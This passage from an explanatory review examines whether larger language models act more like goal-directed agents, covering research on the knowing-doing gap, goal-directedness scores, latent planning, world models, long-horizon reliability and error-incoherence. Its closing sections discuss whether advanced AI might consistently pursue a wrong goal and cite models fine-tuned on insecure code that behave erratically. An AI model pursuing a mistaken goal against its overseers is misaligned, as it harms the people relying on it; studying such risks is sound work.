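Schmied and colleagues also tested whether a model acts on its own correct calculations. They prompted the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every arm's score and then choose an arm based on the scores. In 87% of its answers, the arm with the highest calculated score was the correct one. When the calculation was correct, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time. It chose the best of the arms it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction).

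This is good evidence that knowledge from pretraining doesn't automatically guide a model's choices. It doesn't show how the gap changes with size, because the researchers tested only the largest model. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a three-arm version of the test on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The model calculated correctly only 13.7% of the time and acted on the result in 41.6% of those cases. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a small model may fail at the calculation, before it has a correct result to act on.

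Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, looked for the gap in 18 current systems. They collected 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service and other settings. For each one, they asked the system what to do next and, separately, factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had worked.

| System | Wrong action | Wrong action despite every fact right | Share of wrong actions with every fact right |
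|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 43.1% | 23.9% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 20.7% | 16.2% | 78% |
| GPT-6.1 | 11.6% | 9.9% | 85% |

The last column rises with better models mainly because they make fewer mistakes about the facts, rather than because the gap grows. A system that never misread anything would score 100% in that column even if it rarely chose wrongly. A more informative measure is how often a system chose wrongly when it had every fact right. This was 37% for the 9-billion-parameter model, 19% for the 27-billion-parameter model and about 10% for GPT-6.1. Stronger systems have a smaller gap, though size may not be the reason. The two Qwen models belong to different generations, and only GPT-6.1 reasoned before answering.

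The factual questions didn't always cover everything the decision required, so some of these errors may not be failures to act on knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore generated situations in which the answers were enough to determine the right action. Models that could read every fact, and could choose perfectly when given a list of the facts, still lost 20 to 45 percentage points of accuracy when they had to do both at once. A few lines of code that combined a model's own answers raised its accuracy to between 96% and 100%. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) likewise concludes, from experiments in simple grid worlds, that some failures come from how a model turns information into action.

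### Measuring goal-directedness

A model that measures a block carelessly may be bad at measuring or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average return on a task, R₀ is the return from acting at random, and R_c is the return the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than chance.

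In one task, the model picks two blocks from a set to build the tallest possible tower. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. With five blocks, two chosen at random total 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest total 17.5. If a model measures well enough to average 17.2 centimetres but only averages 16.1, it has gained 1.1 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 2.2, so its goal-directedness is 0.5.

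To estimate R_c, the researchers first had each model only measure a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random mistakes and distracting Wikipedia passages.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most didn't fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but it didn't, and it built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable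 trait.

The method assumes that a model can see how the smaller tasks fit together, and the researchers' reading of the transcripts mostly supports this. A low score may also reflect a competing aim. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and that training might also lead a model to stop measuring early.

None of this shows the effect of size, because the companies had not published the models' parameter counts and the models also differed in training. Even a proper comparison of sizes would need careful reading, because the sceptic's claim is about return, and a model's return can rise while its goal-directedness falls. If a larger version of the example model could reach the full 17.5 centimetres but averaged only 16.2, it would build taller towers than the smaller one, but its goal-directedness would be lower, at 1.2 / 2.5, or 0.48.

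### Consistent preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether language models choose consistently. They showed models many pairs of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and tried to explain the answers by assigning each outcome a single number, its utility. No set of utilities can describe a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger and more capable models had fewer of these cycles, and utilities fitted their answers better.

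The main criticism is that a forced choice between "A" and "B" leaves no option for "no preference," so a habit in how a model answers may look like a value. Some models, for instance, tend to pick whichever option comes first. Asking each question in both orders makes such a model look indifferent, but doesn't show how it would respond if it could decline to choose. Part of the rise in consistency could also come from larger models losing such habits, as the largest Gemma 2 model lost the habit of copying.

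Consistency is useful to an agent with a goal, but it doesn't measure how good the agent's choices are. A courier who prefers the motorway every morning, wet or dry, is consistent and still has a regret of 2.5 minutes a day.

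## Whether larger models plan internally

A model's return measures how good its choices were but not how it made them. A larger model may choose better because it copies good choices with less noise, which smoothing would explain. It may also contain something a smaller model lacks, such as a representation of a future outcome that influences its earlier actions. Smoothing gives no reason to expect that, so researchers have to examine the networks' internal workings to tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

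### Choosing a word to suit a later one

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for plans that language models form without writing them down. They set two conditions, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write something earlier that prepares for the word. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" in any case.

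Hanna and Ameisen's main test used the English articles "a" and "an". A model has to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". If the next noun will be "accountant", the model should first write "an". The test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". They ran it on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. On the examples that called for "a", the more common article, all five models were right more than 80% of the time. On the "an" examples, the two smallest models always chose "a", the middle two improved with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

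The smaller models could often predict which word should come later. In a second task, a sentence said that there were 5 dogs and 4 of them left, and the model had to continue from "Now there". Small models could compute that one dog remained, but they wrote "there are 1 dog".

To find out how the models chose, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate part of each layer's activity into a long list of features. Nearly all the features are inactive at any moment, and ideally each responds to a single concept. The researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active just before the article and either made the planned noun more likely or responded strongly to texts containing it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they strengthened other features that promoted "an".

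Hanna and Ameisen then switched the planning features off when a model had produced the right article, and multiplied the features' activity by five when it had produced the wrong one. On the "an" examples, switching the features off made the right article less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on the "a" examples, where a model can be right by defaulting to "a". Amplifying random features didn't help.

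A feature for "accountant" might also promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To check this, the researchers amplified the planning features again while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect had depended on the intermediate features that promote an article.

This mechanism serves a future outcome, although the outcome is only one word away. Because "an" is also the best prediction of the next word, the plan is just a way to reduce the loss. Training on prediction alone can therefore produce a simple form of planning.

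Some of the improvement with size still looks like smoothing. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models already had planning features, and amplifying those features corrected many mistakes. Far fewer of them were active when these models failed than when they succeeded. Growth from 4 to 14 billion parameters seems to have made an existing mechanism more reliable. The two smallest models seldom had any planning features active, so the mechanism seems to appear between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which is broadly consistent with the skills model of Michaud and colleagues.

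The size at which models succeed also depends on the task and the training. The 8-billion-parameter model already solved the dog task perfectly, while no model chose the Spanish article "la" correctly more than 60% of the time. All these models had been trained further after pretraining. Their base versions, which lacked that training, did slightly better at choosing "an", so that ability doesn't depend on it. But no base model reliably wrote "there is 1 dog", even though they could do the subtraction.

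### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model planned ahead when completing rhymed couplets. The model represented a rhyming word such as "rabbit" before starting the second line, then wrote a line that led up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind in Qwen-3. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. It usually began the second line without much preparation. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the sound it had to match from the first line.

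To test for planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and amplifying those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Backward planning would also have made the rest of the second line lead more naturally to the new rhyme. To check this, the researchers removed the last word from the original and new second lines and had the models complete both, while still steering them towards the new rhyme. The models produced that rhyme about equally often for both, so the new lines did not lead to it any more naturally.

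Larger models showed some planning over short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" could be active early enough to produce "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in unrelated stories, larger models more often wrote a suitable lead-in to the word. But even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of outputs made sense, contained the intended word and led up to it.

Backward planning thus develops more slowly with size than forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it is hard to learn and that pretraining does little to encourage it. During pretraining, the model always receives the correct previous words, even where it would have chosen badly. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own words, so preparing for later words may help it more. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, better planning in newer systems may come as much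 from reinforcement learning as from size.

Evidence from other model families also suggests that size alone isn't enough for a model to plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested couplets on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They copied a model's activations at the line break of one couplet into a couplet with a different rhyme. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, this switched the second line to the source couplet's rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model or the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line.

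### Why a predictable answer need not be a planned one

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a broader claim about planning in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They trained probes, small networks that read information from a larger network's activations, using only the model's activations on the prompt. The probes predicted, well above chance, how long the model's answer would be, which animal would appear in its story and which option it would choose after reasoning. Within each of four model families, the probes worked better on larger models, but probes on a larger model from one family didn't always outperform those on a smaller model from another.

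Dong and colleagues call this response planning, but a probe can predict an answer that the model hasn't planned. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, even though the model only has to follow a fixed sequence. Researchers need an intervention to show whether a model uses the information that a probe detects in its activations.

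Ma and Rui's probes found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But their interventions showed that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model used the information at that point. Someone who used only the probes might conclude that planning had emerged with scale in every family.

Hanna and Ameisen also repeated the test with animals in stories. They found pairs of prompts that led a model to write about different animals, then replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from the other. The story switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The words before the animal also gave little sign of preparation. For example, one story introduced a "small, curious fox", a description that fits many other animals. The intervention could have missed a plan stored across several positions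 in the prompt, but it replaced the activations that the researchers' probes had used to predict the animal.

### Two planning abilities

Planning a sequence of actions, such as a delivery route, requires more than preparing for one later word. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on formal puzzles that specify a starting situation, the available actions and a goal. The puzzles covered eight subtasks with 130 questions each. The models came from the Qwen (mainly Qwen3.5), Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 families, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. They answered directly, after written reasoning or inside a harness that let them keep notes in files.

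Some subtasks concern single actions and their immediate effects. For a courier, these would be whether a van can enter a street and where it will be afterwards. Other subtasks concern all possible futures, such as whether any route can deliver a certain parcel or whether every route has to cross a particular bridge.

Huang and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In its simplest form, each model has one ability θ and each question one difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

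σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. The version that best explained the results has two abilities, and each question has a difficulty for each of them:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a model's first ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 3, but its second falls short by 2. The two probabilities are 95% and 12%, so the model has an 11% chance of answering correctly. Even unlimited improvement in the first ability would raise this only to 12%. If the two abilities could compensate for each other, the differences would add up to 1 and the chance would be 73%.

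The researchers call the first ability operational reasoning and the second structural enumeration. The two responded very differently to size and to extra computation:

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of the logarithm of size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Written reasoning instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Harness with note files instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

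Larger models were much better at working out what an action does, but hardly better at telling which goals are reachable. A sceptic would expect this, since predicting an action's immediate effect is much closer to next-token prediction than considering every possible sequence of actions is.

The division into two abilities is less certain than the table suggests. On answers held back from the fitting, the two-ability formula predicted 86.1% correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single-ability formula. One of the structural subtasks was also so hard that the models got only 3% of questions right when they had to produce the answer themselves, which leaves little room for a trend with size. Such low scores can't be the whole explanation, because the models got between 24% and 30% right on the other two structural subtasks.

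Huang and colleagues also gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model a complete and correct list of the situations that could arise. Its accuracy on questions about reachable goals rose from 57% to 70%. When it had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program misrepresented the puzzle or enumerated it wrongly. The model was therefore much better at using a list than at making one. But a correct list didn't help with questions about what every successful plan has to include, so the lack of a list can't explain all the difficulty.

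The researchers also gave models possible answers and asked whether each one was valid. The models were right 50% of the time on average, while probes that read their activations were right 66% of the time. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The gap was especially large for questions about the result of an action, where the probes were right 88% of the time.

This resembles the knowing-doing gap, but it is weaker evidence for that gap than models' failures to act on a correct written calculation. The probe learned from examples labelled valid or invalid, so it may have picked up information that the model could not use. On two of the three structural subtasks, the probe was right only about 58% of the time, so the models seem to lack much of the relevant information. The study didn't test proprietary frontier models, which might be better at these subtasks because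 of their size, training or both.

### What a capable agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent competent at enough long-term goals must contain a world model, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation.

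Their agent receives a goal made of up to n steps and chooses actions to achieve it. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can set the agent goals and observe its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose someone wants to learn from a courier's choices how often a tunnel jams. The courier will drive through it 100 times and must first commit to one of two goals, meeting at most r jams or meeting more than r. A competent courier picks the likelier one. If the courier switches to "at most r" when r reaches about 30, the tunnel must jam on about 30% of trips.

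With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points, and for goals with 10,001 steps it is at most 0.75 points. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate would reveal P to within about 2 points on goals of that length. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, so its choices can be perfect without revealing anything about these probabilities.

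Tests of the method used agents in a simulated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. As the agents learned from more data, they could achieve longer goals, and the world models extracted from their choices became more accurate. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow for. The original proof also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that can't observe everything relevant and to less general agents.

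The theorem supports part of the case for better prediction, because an agent must learn the consequences of its actions to become good at a wide range of long-term goals. The theorem applies to networks of any size, so it doesn't show that making a network larger will produce this knowledge.

An agent may contain an accurate world model and still choose badly, because it also needs a goal and a way to compare results. The courier firm's large model, for example, chose badly when it copied the drivers' most likely choice. Richens and colleagues point out that they proved only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

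A network trained on simulated taxi journeys through Manhattan has an accurate internal map but still navigates poorly. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that the network's routes implied an incoherent street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same network. They could read the taxi's current position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose a correct turn from there. Its illegal turns came mostly from interference between the overlapping representations of different intersections, which caused the network to lose track of the taxi's position.

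A smaller network, with the same number of layers but about a quarter of the width and roughly a seventeenth of the parameters, had a comparable map and navigated better than the larger one. It reached its destination on 77.5% of journeys with forced detours, compared with 63.1% for the larger network. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, so it doesn't establish a trend. Training data made a bigger difference. Networks trained on the shortest routes had much poorer maps than those trained on random wandering, probably because wandering covers far more of the city's possible turns.

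### Whether larger world models are sounder

An accurate predictor may not have learned the rules that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. They fitted formulas to its predictions for five sets of solar systems and got five different, nonsensical laws. They used only one size of network for the orbits, so this doesn't show whether a larger one would have learned Newton's law.

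Studies that varied model size have reached different conclusions. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) reports that when one world model learned 26 Atari games together, increasing its size improved its predictions in every game once it was large enough to fit its training data. Policies trained inside the more accurate models also played better. When a separate model learned each game, the effect of size varied by game.

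*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) found that larger networks were no better at working out facts that were missing from their training data but followed from it. The simplest world in the study had 1,024 places and two actions, left and right, each of which undid the other. If the training data showed that going left from place 2 leads to place 1, it followed that going right from place 1 leads back to place 2. The researchers left some of these return moves out of the data and tested whether networks could work them out.

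Networks that learned to predict each next place fitted the journeys in the data perfectly but got almost none of those missing from it right. Increasing the network from 0.33 to 5.6 million parameters made no difference. A network with 10 million parameters also failed in a world with 8,192 places, even when it trained for much longer. Detkov and Thomson then trained a network of that size on the same journeys but hid the intermediate places, so it had to combine two actions to predict where a journey ended. It got 97% of the missing journeys right.

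The Atari study measured how well larger models predicted the games they had learned, while Detkov and Thomson tested models on consequences that the training data implied but never showed. A larger network could get better at predicting games without getting better at inferring such consequences. Detkov and Thomson's networks were too small to show what happens at frontier scale, but they found a similar gap in language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They trained these models on articles about family relationships and other facts, then tested them on facts that each followed from two others. The models got 81% right if the articles had left out the intermediate person, and none if the articles had named every step. The models couldn't look up the facts or reason in writing, so the test measured only what they had worked out during training.

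These errors also affected decisions. Detkov and Thomson gave networks with each kind of training the same search procedure and asked them to find the shortest routes to goals that required a missing journey. In the simple left-and-right world, the networks that had learned to combine actions scored 0.97 out of 1 for efficiency, and those that had learned to predict only the next place scored 0.05. In scanned models of real homes, search with the second kind of network failed to reach 40% of the goals because it planned routes through moves that didn't exist. A planner that used the recorded moves instead of the network's predictions failed on 4%.

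## Whether larger models stay on course over many steps

On a long task, a slight difference in how reliably an agent carries out each step can decide whether it finishes at all, so a larger model might achieve much more than a smaller one without being any better at planning.

### Even odds of finishing

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t, just as for an answer that needs every token to be right. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the number of steps the agent can complete with even odds, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call its horizon length:

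H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps with even odds | Steps with 80% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times as long. When p is close to 1, the horizon is approximately 0.693 / (1 − p), which is inversely proportional to the error rate.

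LeCun used the same assumptions in a 2023 talk to argue that errors make language models bound to fail on long outputs. Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion. If accuracy rises from 84% to 92%, then to 96% and 98%, each gain is about half the one before, but the horizon doubles each time, from 4 steps to 8, 16 and 32. A test of short questions would show progress slowing over the same period.

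Even so, extending the horizon takes large increases in model size. If the error rate per step fell as fast as the size penalty in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with ten times as many parameters would have 46% of the original error rate and a horizon 2.2 times as long. Multiplying the horizon by 2.2 again would take another tenfold increase in parameters.

### When errors are not independent

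Real tasks depart from these assumptions in both directions. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step but notices and repairs nine of every ten mistakes has the same horizon as one that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none. An agent can also check its work within a step. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through a chain of 196 dependent tool calls. A 50% chance of completing 196 steps requires 99.65% accuracy on each. The system made its arithmetic reliable by repeating individual operations and comparing the answers.

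In other results, models do worse than they would if their errors at each step were independent. In *h1* (2025), a model solved 82.8% of single school mathematics problems. With independent errors, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two problems and 47% of chains of four, but it solved only 35.1% and 6.7%. Its accuracy on single problems therefore poorly predicted its accuracy on longer tasks. It improved on longer tasks after reinforcement learning on progressively longer chains.

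A model may also fail at the same step every time. *LEAD* (2026) found that one such step makes a whole task practically impossible, however good the model is at the other steps. A majority vote among several attempts doesn't help.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

A model could fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly or executes the plan poorly. Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by supplying the knowledge and the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct answers after receiving those words in that order are 88 and 57.

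The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, without letting them reason in writing. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best model, the largest Qwen3, the chance of still being right fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

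Larger models lasted for significantly more turns in both families, and the gains didn't seem to shrink as size increased, although three or four sizes are too few to fit a scaling law. Extra knowledge can't explain the improvement, since most of the models could already do a single step almost perfectly. They could also look up numbers or add pairs of numbers for many turns with hardly any mistakes, but had trouble keeping a total while doing both. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) similarly found, with the same Qwen3 models, that inserting blocks of text into the record harmed a running counter far more than the processing of the current step.

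Larger networks may do better because they contain several circuits for the same job, whose errors partly cancel. This would resemble the committee of layers that Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues described. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate the effect by sampling many answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model at each turn and taking a majority vote. Voting helped only slightly. It didn't match a larger model, and it did much worse than step-by-step reasoning with the same number of tokens. So size probably did more than cancel random errors in the final answers, though errors could still cancel inside the network before they affect an answer. The comparison covered only one model.

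These results are evidence against the claim that scale never improves what an agent achieves. They are weaker evidence about how an agent chooses, because the plan left the models nothing to decide. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and can sometimes undo a mistake. *LUMINA* (2026) tested Qwen3 agents with 8 and 32 billion parameters in simple simulated worlds. The agents could get more than 60% of steps right on tasks they almost never completed. Whether scale improves reliability over many steps at all is still an open question, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks.

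### How earlier mistakes cause new ones

The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the adding task went on. The conversation was getting longer, and it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Larger models lost less accuracy this way, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But wrong answers in the record made new mistakes more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, and greater size did not protect against it.

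Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, fits nost's point that a base model continues a text's mistakes too. A larger model may be better at picking up the pattern of mistakes, which would make it better at predicting the text but worse at keeping accurate records. A driving model trained to imitate human drivers has a similar problem when one wrong turn leads to others.

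Qwen3 models with thinking mode on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning had trained them to reason before answering, which may have made them aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Gemma 3 models that merely followed an instruction to think step by step still copied their mistakes.

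Keeping only the most recent turns in the record also helped, although this works only when a task doesn't depend on older information. Asking models to check their earlier answers was less effective, because checking used up their context and led to new mistakes. Self-conditioning is therefore an example of a weakness that other changes fixed but increasing model size did not.

Self-conditioning may also matter outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts by AI agents and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in simulated household chores. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step in such a task was wrong.

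Written reasoning made an even larger difference when a model had to add many numbers in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 (about 670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Of two agents that fail equally often, one may make the same mistake every time while the other makes a different mistake on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the mix of consistent and varying mistakes changes with scale. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to behave erratically.

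They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how far individual results scatter around that average. Suppose a delivery robot should stop at a door. With a small model, it stops 2 metres past the door half the time and 10 metres past it the other half. With a larger model, it stops 2 metres short of the door half the time and 4 metres past it the other half.

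| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Average overshoot | 6 m | 1 m |
| Bias² | 36 | 1 |
| Variance | 16 | 9 |
| Total error | 52 | 10 |
| Variance as a share of error | 31% | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last row error-incoherence. A value of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and 1 means its errors are entirely scatter.

The researchers measured error-incoherence on multiple-choice questions with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, all reasoning in writing. They collected 30 answers to each question and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, since longer reasoning usually went with lower accuracy. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions, bias fell at about the usual rate but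 variance fell more slowly, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on hard questions from MMLU, an exam-style test, but Llama 3 models didn't.

Error-incoherence also rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On the exam questions, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Even when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, longer attempts had more scattered errors than shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

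### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

Exam questions don't require an agent to pursue a goal over many steps, so Hägele and colleagues also built a small task that does. They used a quadratic function of four variables:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

This describes a four-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at b. The researchers chose the matrix A so that the bowl curves about 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. A simple hand-written optimiser moved downhill in small steps of equal length. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its runs and trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each next step, written out as digits.

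Each trained model then had to descend on its own from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each. Larger models had a lower prediction loss, followed the optimiser's path for longer and ended closer to the minimum. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

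This reading is reasonable, but the measurement allows another one. The models always wrote their most likely digits, so their choices weren't random, and the variance came from runs that started and ended in different places. If the starting points lay evenly around the bottom of the bowl, a model that always stopped halfway down would have no bias, even though it made the same kind of mistake every time. The split between bias and variance therefore can't fully separate knowing the objective from pursuing it steadily.

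### Fewer errors with a larger share of scatter

Sinha and colleagues found that larger models are steadier over many steps, while Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors are sometimes more erratic. These findings are compatible because Sinha and colleagues measured how long models go without a mistake, and error-incoherence describes the mistakes that remain. In the robot example, the larger model has less bias, less variance and less than a fifth of the smaller model's total error, but variance makes up 90% of the larger model's error.

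The adding task shows how a long task can produce scatter. A model that makes a mistake at turn 8 in one attempt and at turn 13 in another will usually give two different wrong totals. A larger model that makes fewer mistakes will be right more often, but its wrong totals may be just as scattered.

Total error matters more than the share from each kind of error when judging whether scale improves decisions. A courier firm would prefer the robot with an error of 10 to the one with an error of 52, regardless of the mix of errors in each.

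### Disputes over error-incoherence

The study first called its measure "incoherence", which critics said suggested something much broader. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a nearly perfect model could count as highly incoherent if its tiny remaining error were mostly variance, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. He also thought the results on model size were mixed at best. For example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups given to Gemma 3. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so varied behaviour need not be a fault.

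One of the study's authors agreed in the same discussion that the word had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the study. He said the measure was only ever about the make-up of errors, and that mostly scattered errors would be reassuring in a very capable model because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one attempt to the next. He also said that more intelligent systems had more incoherent errors in two of three settings. One of those two is a survey in which 11 people ranked AI models, animals, people and organizations, which is weak evidence about neural networks. The revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which the evidence supports better.

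The most damaging criticism is that error-incoherence can be higher for a more consistent model. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) showed that on multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of times a model departs from its own most common answer, divided by the number of times it is wrong. Suppose two models answer two questions ten times each. The small model gets question A right six times and always gives the same wrong answer to question B. It departs from its usual answers 4 times and is wrong 14 times, so it scores 29%. The large model gets each question right nine times. It departs from its usual answers twice and is wrong twice, so it scores 100%.

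The score can therefore rise just because a model has stopped being consistently wrong. Hägele and colleagues report similar results with a measure based on squared error, but that measure has much the same problem. In this example, it would rise from 17% to 90% if the small model's wrong answers to question A are all the same.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original answers with four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, so the larger models contradicted themselves less. The criticism doesn't apply to the optimiser experiment, which had no multiple-choice answers.

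Their own experiments show that training can change a model's consistency without changing its size. They asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 questions with clear or high-stakes answers, 20 times each, and the models rarely contradicted themselves. Versions of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure computer code, contradicted themselves much more often. One of these versions gave five incompatible kinds of answer when asked who it was.

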